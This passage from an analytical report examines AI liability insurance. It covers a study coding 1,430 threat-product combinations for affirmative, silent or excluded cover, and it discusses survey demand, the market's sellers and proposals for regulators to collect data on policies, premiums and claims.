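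There is equally little evidence that the new AI policies pay claims. None of the specialist products that Leung and colleagues examined had a published loss development triangle, the table insurers use to track how claims from each policy year grow over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has a longer record but does not publish separate loss figures for aiSure. Buyers therefore cannot compare how often these insurers pay.

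### Counting what insurers say they cover

In June 2026, Leung and colleagues published the most detailed map of the market, which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They took the threats mainly from security catalogues, including those of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, and MITRE, a US research organisation. The threats include prompt injection, deepfake fraud and model drift. The 26 insurance items are 14 products and endorsements that claim to cover AI, six older types of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions.

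This produces a grid of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently gave each combination one of four codes. They marked it "affirmative" if the insurer's public materials named the threat or used words broad enough to include it, "excluded" if an exclusion plainly applied to it, and "silent" if a policy might or might not cover it. The fourth code was for combinations where the insurer had no public position. The coders used language models to find sources but made the decisions themselves, and they chose the more cautious code when they could not agree.

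| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% is an upper bound because the coders worked mostly from marketing rather than policies. If an insurer's website advertises cover for hallucinations, the combination counts as affirmative, even though the policy may pay only $25,000 for such a claim, or pay only if the system's accuracy has fallen below an agreed level. Leung and colleagues expect that a study of policy wordings would find substantially less affirmative cover.

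Two products with broad marketing account for more than a third of the affirmative codes. AIUC has 44 and the AI endorsement to Coalition's cyber policy has 41. AIUC has published little about its policy terms. If the coders had marked its 44 combinations as silent until it published a wording, the affirmative share would have been 43%.

The coders' choices also affect the excluded share, but in the other direction. They counted 39 threats for Berkley's exclusion but only 3 for the ISO forms. If they had read the ISO forms as broadly and counted 39 there too, the excluded share would have risen to 26% and the affirmative share would have fallen to 49%, assuming the additional combinations previously had no position. So the study is good evidence that insurers are adding AI cover and excluding AI risks at the same time, but not that more than half of AI risk has cover.

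The percentages also don't measure policies or premiums, so 52.7% is not the chance that an insurer will pay for an AI agent's mistake. Each combination counts once, however much insurance is sold. Any insurer that uses ISO's wording can adopt CG 40 47, but that form would add only three combinations to the total even if it were on a million policies, while AIUC would add 44 even if it had ten customers. Some of the threats also overlap, such as prompt injection through a user's message and through a web page, so a product that covers both is counted twice for nearly the same promise.

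A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Leung and colleagues report that the number of products covering a threat had little to do with how often it occurred. Seven products cover model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The incident data probably understate drift, since a loan model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news. Still, the pattern suggests that insurers have designed cover for failures they can measure, which are not always those that most often harm customers.

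Leung and colleagues expect silent cover to shrink over the next one to two years as insurers either grant AI cover or exclude it. They say their account would look weaker if AI insurers pulled back after early losses, or if exclusions remained limited to a few threats. The September report that most insurers were still silent suggests that much of this change has yet to happen.

### What businesses want and what they buy

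Surveys show strong interest in AI insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders want cover tailored to the risks of advanced AI, and about 60% say they have deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. The Geneva Association, an international insurance think tank, also found wide interest in a survey of about 600 business insurance buyers.

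But respondents can say in a survey that insurance would be useful without committing to buy it. A retailer might want cover for its refund agent until it sees a $125,000 quote, a $5,000 retention on every claim and a list of conditions. It might also want AI cover but not buy any because it assumes its current policies already cover the agent.

Losses are a better sign of the need for cover than opinions, but the available figures are hard to use. In the Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals reported policyholders with AI-related losses. The survey did not measure the size of those losses, so it can't show how many of them insurance would have paid for.

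Businesses that want to buy AI cover have a growing choice of sellers. PYMNTS, citing The Information, lists Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as sellers of separate AI liability policies, alongside Munich Re and Armilla. Limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, so small firms as well as large ones can get a quote. It is unclear how many have bought cover, because neither the sellers nor regulators appear to have published totals for policies sold or premiums collected.

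Contractors may have fewer options than other buyers. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no admitted insurer offering them a separate policy to restore the AI cover that the exclusions remove. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber risks from CGL policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Contractors may still find AI cover in the surplus-lines market, but a small building firm is less likely to have a broker who looks there.

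Deloitte projects that annual AI insurance premiums could reach as much as $4.8 billion by 2032, about a third of what cyber insurers collected worldwide in 2025. How many businesses that would cover depends on the average premium. Insurers would need to sell 4.8 million policies at an average of $1,000, but only 48,000 at $100,000, which would make AI insurance a product for large companies.

Premiums for AI policies could also grow without adding much protection. Suppose a software firm pays $80,000 for an E&O policy that silently covers its AI agents. At renewal, the insurer excludes AI and cuts the price to $60,000, and the firm buys a separate AI policy for $20,000. AI premiums have risen by $20,000, but the firm spends the same as before and may have roughly the same cover.

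Trout and colleagues want the NAIC and the Council of Lloyd's, which governs the London market, to encourage or require insurers to report on AI cover. The reports could include the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums that goes to claims. Those figures would show whether businesses are buying AI insurance and whether it pays out. To measure exclusions, regulators would also need to ask insurers how many policies have an AI exclusion and how many claims they have refused because of one.
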